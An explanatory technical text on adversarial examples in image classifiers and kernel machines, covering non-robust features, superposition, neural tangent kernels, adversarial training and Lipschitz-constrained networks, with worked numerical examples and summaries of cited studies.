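*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to non-robust features. A feature is any function that turns an input into a number. It is useful if the number predicts the label, and non-robust if a small adversarial change can reverse the prediction. Real images contain many useful but non-robust patterns that people can't make sense of. These patterns help a network classify ordinary images, so a network that relies on them is not malfunctioning.

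Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class at random and use a gradient attack to change the image slightly until the network gives it that class.
3. Relabel the changed image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on the relabelled images only, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

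The new network got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing, which it could not have done if the perturbations were meaningless. In a stricter version, all the training images of a class, such as dogs, received the same wrong label. The visible features then consistently matched the wrong label, but the new network still got 43.7% of the test images right.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a dataset that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses. Standard training on this dataset produced a network with some robustness, according to *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Neither the architecture nor the training method had changed, so the data must account for part of the fragility.

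Later papers dispute what the features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the features are of little use to models that learn without labels, and that networks trained on the robust dataset mostly failed under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples use no such features and instead exploit flaws specific to one set of weights.

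A linear SVM can also depend on fragile features, even though it doesn't learn features of its own. In the earlier example with two 784-pixel images, the SVM relied heavily on 783 faint differences. These are useful but non-robust, because an attacker can reverse them all at once.

### Superposition

Another explanation is that networks learn superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles, so activating one also changes the measured values of others. This interference rarely matters on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many small ones together.

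Suppose an input consists of four numbers, each measuring the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network compresses the four numbers into two dimensions, placing class 3 opposite class 1 and class 4 opposite class 2. The score for class 1 is then the evidence for class 1 minus the evidence for class 3.

| Input | Evidence for classes 1 to 4 | Scores | Prediction | Correct class |
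|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, −0.5, −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacked | 0.5, 0.4, 0.15, 0 | 0.35, 0.4, −0.35, −0.4 | 2 | 1 |

The attacker makes the model predict class 2 by adding a little evidence for class 3. With four dimensions, each class's score could equal the evidence for that class, and the prediction would change only when the correct answer changed.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested tasks of this kind in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, PGD found perturbations that closely matched the best ones calculated from the overlaps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks with similar feature arrangements.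 The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were uncorrelated, so that the arrangement could differ between networks, and 98% when correlations in the data forced all the networks into the same arrangement.

They then trained vision transformers, a type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final scores. On CIFAR-10, when that layer had two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would disturb the scores of uninvolved classes, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was only 0.16 when the layer had ten dimensions, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with ten dimensions, so overlap in the final layer can't be the main cause there.

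Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions on small models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Training on PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while training on the weaker FGSM attacks raised it only to 128.

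Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, and that the relabelling experiment worked because the perturbations encoded mixtures of useful features. But small changes also fool linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer where features could be superposed. Stevinson and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Superposition could still explain some of the gap between networks and fixed kernels, and recursive feature machines did lose robustness on some datasets as they learned features.

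### Networks that are kernel machines

Very wide networks allow a more direct test, because they can be neural networks and kernel machines at once. Suppose a training step on an input x′ moves the weights along the gradient of the score at x′. To first order, the score at another input x changes in proportion to

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇_w f(x), ∇_w f(x′)⟩,

the dot product of the two weight gradients. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much training on one input changes the score of another.

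In the two-feature network from the earlier sections, the weight gradient at (0.5, 0.4) is (0.7, 1.1) for the output weights, (1, 0.8) for the first unit and (−0.5, −0.4) for the second. At (0.2, 0.4) the first unit is off, so the corresponding parts are (0, 1.4), (0, 0) and (−0.2, −0.4). The kernel value for the two points is the dot product of their gradients, which is 1.80. The value for (0.2, 0.4) with itself is 2.16. A small training step on (0.2, 0.4) that raises its score by 0.0216 therefore raises the score at (0.5, 0.4) by about 0.018.

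The NTK normally changes during training because the weight gradients do. But in an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays constant. Researchers call this lazy training. If the network is trained this way with a squared loss, its average score over random starting weights is a weighted sum of Θ(x, xᵢ) over the training points, which is the form of a kernel machine. Because the architecture determines the kernel, the data determine only the coefficients in the sum.

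Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, attacked neural tangent kernel machines on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and aeroplanes. They computed the kernel machine's input gradient from the architecture and the training data, without any trained network's weights. The resulting perturbations fooled wide two-layer networks about as well as the networks' own gradients did, eventually reducing robust accuracy to 0%. A kernel machine can therefore be very easy to fool.

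Tsilivis and Kempe also found non-robust features inside the kernel. The eigenvectors of the matrix of kernel values between training points split the score into components, which they treat as features. Components with large eigenvalues tended to be robust, and training fits those first. Many later components predicted the label well but failed under FGSM, so a fixed kernel can contain fragile features before training starts. When these components were discarded, the remaining ones could not produce a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

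*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) covers two-layer ReLU networks whose inputs are d-dimensional vectors of length 1. It proves that if every hidden unit's weights stay close enough to their random starting values, then with high probability a single gradient step of about 1/√d on the input flips the prediction. At least 90% of inputs are then misclassified or have an adversarial example within about that distance. The proof doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so even adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further.

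The theorem requires a network width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants. If the constants were 1, d would have to be at least about 3 million for any width to satisfy both bounds, and an MNIST image has only 784 features. The experiments by Wang and colleagues are therefore more relevant to ordinary networks. They confirm that changes of about this length fool trained networks, and that robust accuracy rises when the weights may move further from their starting values. If learning features always made a network fragile, one would expect robust accuracy to fall instead.

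Training also matters when the kernel is fixed. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, studied regression, where the model predicts a number from noisy examples. An attacker may move each test input by up to r, and the model's error is the squared difference between its worst prediction and the true value at the original input. If the true function has smoothness s, no method can reduce this error faster than

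r^(2·min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)),

apart from a constant factor, where n is the number of training examples. An NTK network reaches this rate if training stops early enough. If training continues until the network fits the noisy examples exactly, its error under attack grows without limit as n increases. The kernel is the same in both cases, so only the length of training can explain the difference.

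Even the best possible rate can be slow. With s = 1 and 784 features, a million times as much data would shrink the second term by only 3.5%. The warning about exact fitting may also apply less to clean image data, where labels contain far less noise than the theory assumes. Yadav and colleagues found that kernel ridge regression was fairly robust on images of clothing and handwriting even though it nearly fits its training data.

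Kernel machines and networks are less distinct than this comparison suggests. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that some infinitely wide networks are kernel machines even when they learn features, with kernels that depend on the data. Robustness must therefore depend on which kernel a model has and how training sets its weights.

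### What the standard loss leaves out

A standard loss depends only on the scores at the training inputs. Suppose the training inputs are −1, with label −1, and +1, with label +1. The scores f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 3 sin(πx) are equal at both inputs, so any such loss has the same value for f and g. But an attacker starting from the input +1 has to move it a distance of 1 to change the predicted label under f, and only 0.12 under g.

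Part of the kernel architecture's apparent advantage may come from training. Kernel training penalizes ‖f‖, and this penalty usually limits the slope of a Gaussian kernel machine's score more tightly than weight decay limits the slope of a network's score.

Adversarial training addresses the omission by replacing the loss at each training point with the worst loss within the attacker's budget. For a small ℓ∞ budget, the first-order expansion used to derive FGSM gives

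max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + ε‖∇ₓloss(x, y)‖₁.

Adversarial training with a small budget is approximately standard training plus a penalty on the input gradient. With an ℓ2 budget, the penalty uses the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

In the two-feature network at (0.5, 0.4), with label +1, the logistic loss is 0.554 and the ℓ1 norm of its input gradient is 6.38.

| Budget ε | Worst loss by the approximation | True worst loss |
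|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.618 | 0.621 |
| 0.03 | 0.746 | 0.771 |
| 0.2 | 1.83 | 2.22 |

Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed almost the same penalty in the early 1990s, long before the work on adversarial examples. They added the squared length of the loss's input gradient to the training objective to make networks more accurate on new data. In their method, called double backpropagation, one backward pass computes the input gradient and a second differentiates the penalty with respect to the weights.

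A network can reduce a penalty on the gradient of the loss without becoming harder to attack. Multiplying the example network's output weights by 100 raises its score from 0.3 to 30, where the logistic loss is almost flat. In another case of gradient masking, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient falls from 6.38 to about 10⁻¹⁰ although the boundary hasn't moved. Training on attacked inputs prevents this if the attack works, because changing each feature by 0.03 gives the scaled network a score of −15 and a loss of 15.

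### Min-max adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to search for the worst loss directly, so their method doesn't rely on the approximation when the budget is large. For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD to find a perturbation of each image that raises the loss.
2. Hold the perturbed images fixed and update the weights to lower the loss on them.
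3. Repeat with the next batch and the updated weights.

The name "min-max" comes from minimising over the weights a loss that the attack maximises over the inputs.

With standard training, their wide CIFAR-10 network was 95.2% accurate on clean images but only 3.5% accurate under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained version described earlier was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under the attack. The same architecture can therefore be far more robust than standard training makes it. Adversarial training also made LeNet much more robust on KMNIST in the study by Yadav and colleagues.

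The loss of eight percentage points in clean accuracy fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If fragile features help classify ordinary images, a network trained not to use them should make more mistakes on those images. In that case the two explanations are compatible, because the data contain fragile features and the standard loss does not penalize a network for using them.

Adversarial training also changes which features a network has. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the NTK of convolutional networks of ordinary width, where it changes during training. In adversarial training, the kernel changed direction further and faster than in standard training, then settled much sooner. It also gave more weight to its largest eigenvalues, which in fixed kernels belong to the most robust features. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) reports similar results from another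 group. A network can thus replace a fragile kernel with a more robust one, whereas a machine with a fixed kernel can only change the weights in its sum.

But adversarial training is slow. With seven PGD steps, it took Shafahi and colleagues about seven times as long as standard training. The best results also need large networks and a lot of extra data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network partly on images from a generative model. It reached about 94% accuracy on clean images and 74% under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to the usual 8/255. Training took 20% less computation than the previous best method, which had reached about 71% under AutoAttack. They predicted that larger networks and datasets would raise robust accuracy only slowly, to a limit of about 90%. They estimated a similar limit for people, because some attacked images no longer match their original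 labels.

The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Better training and more computation have since greatly improved robustness, but accuracy under attack is still about 20 points below the same network's clean accuracy.

### Networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity

Another intervention limits the Lipschitz constant of every layer. Luo and colleagues describe several ways of doing this with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The ReLU's constant is also 1, so a network of orthogonal layers and ReLUs has a constant of at most 1, however deep it is.

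Ordinary gradient steps would not keep a matrix orthogonal. One solution is the Cayley transform. Training adjusts a matrix B that equals minus its own transpose, and the layer uses

W = (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹,

which is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix with 2 in the upper right corner, −2 in the lower left and zeros elsewhere, W is a rotation by a quarter turn. An alternative, Björck orthogonalisation, starts with any suitable matrix and repeatedly corrects it until it is almost orthogonal. Both methods add matrix calculations to training, but unlike adversarial training they need no attack.

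With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and two classes, the guaranteed safe ℓ2 distance is |f(x)|. With more classes, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the input, so the safe distance is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. If the gap is 0.5, no change shorter than 0.35 can alter the predicted class.

The constraint also changes how training lowers an ordinary loss. Training can lower a standard network's loss by enlarging its scores. The constraint prevents this, so training has to move the boundary further from the training points. The constrained network is still deep and still learns its features, which shows that neither property has to make a network highly sensitive.

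The guarantee is weaker when the attack is bounded in the ℓ∞ norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so the guarantee would cover it only if the two highest scores differed by 2.46. Limiting every layer also restricts which functions a network can represent, as Huster and colleagues showed for |x| in the ℓ∞ norm.

### Adversarial training for kernel machines

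If the training objective matters, changing it should make kernel machines more robust too. The adv-SVM method, which Wu and colleagues published in 2021, trains a kernel SVM against disturbances in the feature space. With a Gaussian kernel, an input change of length ε moves Φ(x) by ε′ = √(2 − 2exp(−γε²)), so the worst hinge loss is at most

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε′‖f‖).

This bound is convex and can be computed without searching for adversarial examples. To handle large datasets, adv-SVM approximates the kernel with random features and randomly samples features and training points for each update. Like other feature-space methods, it also guards against disturbances that no input can produce.

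*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* applies the same idea to squared error. If an adversary can move Φ(x) by up to δ, the worst error is exactly

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

For a target of 1, a score of 0.8, δ = 0.1 and ‖f‖ = 2, the error rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The method minimises the average by solving a series of kernel ridge regressions, each with new weights on the training points. It usually needs only a few regressions, but the number of operations in each is proportional to n³. Unlike ordinary ridge regression, it lets the user choose a good penalty without knowing how noisy the data are.

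Yadav and colleagues instead work in the input space. For two classes and an ℓ∞ budget, they minimise

Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ε Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The middle term comes from the first-order expansion. It penalises the gradient of the score, not of the loss, so greater confidence doesn't reduce the penalty. The expansion multiplies each gradient by the slope of the logistic loss, which is never steeper than 1. Yadav and colleagues replace that slope with 1 to keep the problem convex, which makes the penalty too strong for points the model already classifies confidently. At a correct score of 3, the true slope is 0.047, so the penalty is 21 times as large as the expansion implies.

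The usual sum of kernel values is no longer enough to solve this problem, because the objective now depends on slopes as well as scores. The solution has the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ) + Σ βᵢ·∂k(x, xᵢ)/∂xᵢ,

where each βᵢ is a vector with one number per feature. For a Gaussian kernel, the new term for xᵢ is 2γ·βᵢ·(x − xᵢ)·k(x, xᵢ). At xᵢ itself this term is zero, but its gradient is 2γβᵢ. Training can therefore use it to flatten the score around a training point without changing the score at that point.

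The algorithm keeps a perturbation δᵢ for each training point. At each step, it moves δᵢ along the current input gradient and clips every entry to [−ε, ε], much as PGD does. It also subtracts a multiple of δᵢ from βᵢ, which reduces the slope in the direction of the attack.

With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the extra terms increase the number of coefficients in the two-class version from 60,000 to 47 million. A direct extension to ten classes would need 471 million. Yadav and colleagues proved that an optimal solution needs only about 48 million, but restricting the model to that form makes the problem non-convex, so they solve it approximately. The method also needs a kernel with second derivatives, which excludes the Laplacian kernel.

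On Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, the new penalty made Gaussian logistic regression more robust. Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest change that fooled each model on individual images. By this measure, the penalized model was the most robust they tested, ahead of networks adversarially trained with the same budget. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean Fashion-MNIST images. Part of the gain in robustness may be gradient masking, because a penalty that flattens the score around training points could weaken gradient attacks as well as move the boundary.

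Training took far longer than for the networks. Yadav and colleagues give these approximate times for one ten-class model on Fashion-MNIST:

| Model | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 300 seconds | 900 seconds |
| LeNet | 240 seconds | 720 seconds |
| Gaussian logistic regression | 30 seconds | 86,000 seconds |

Adversarial training of the kernel machine kept the same kernel and the same loss on clean images, so the gain in measured robustness came from the new penalty and the derivative terms. Robustness in kernel machines, as in networks, therefore depends partly on the training objective. Adversarial training took three times as long as standard training for each network and nearly 2,900 times as long for the kernel machine.
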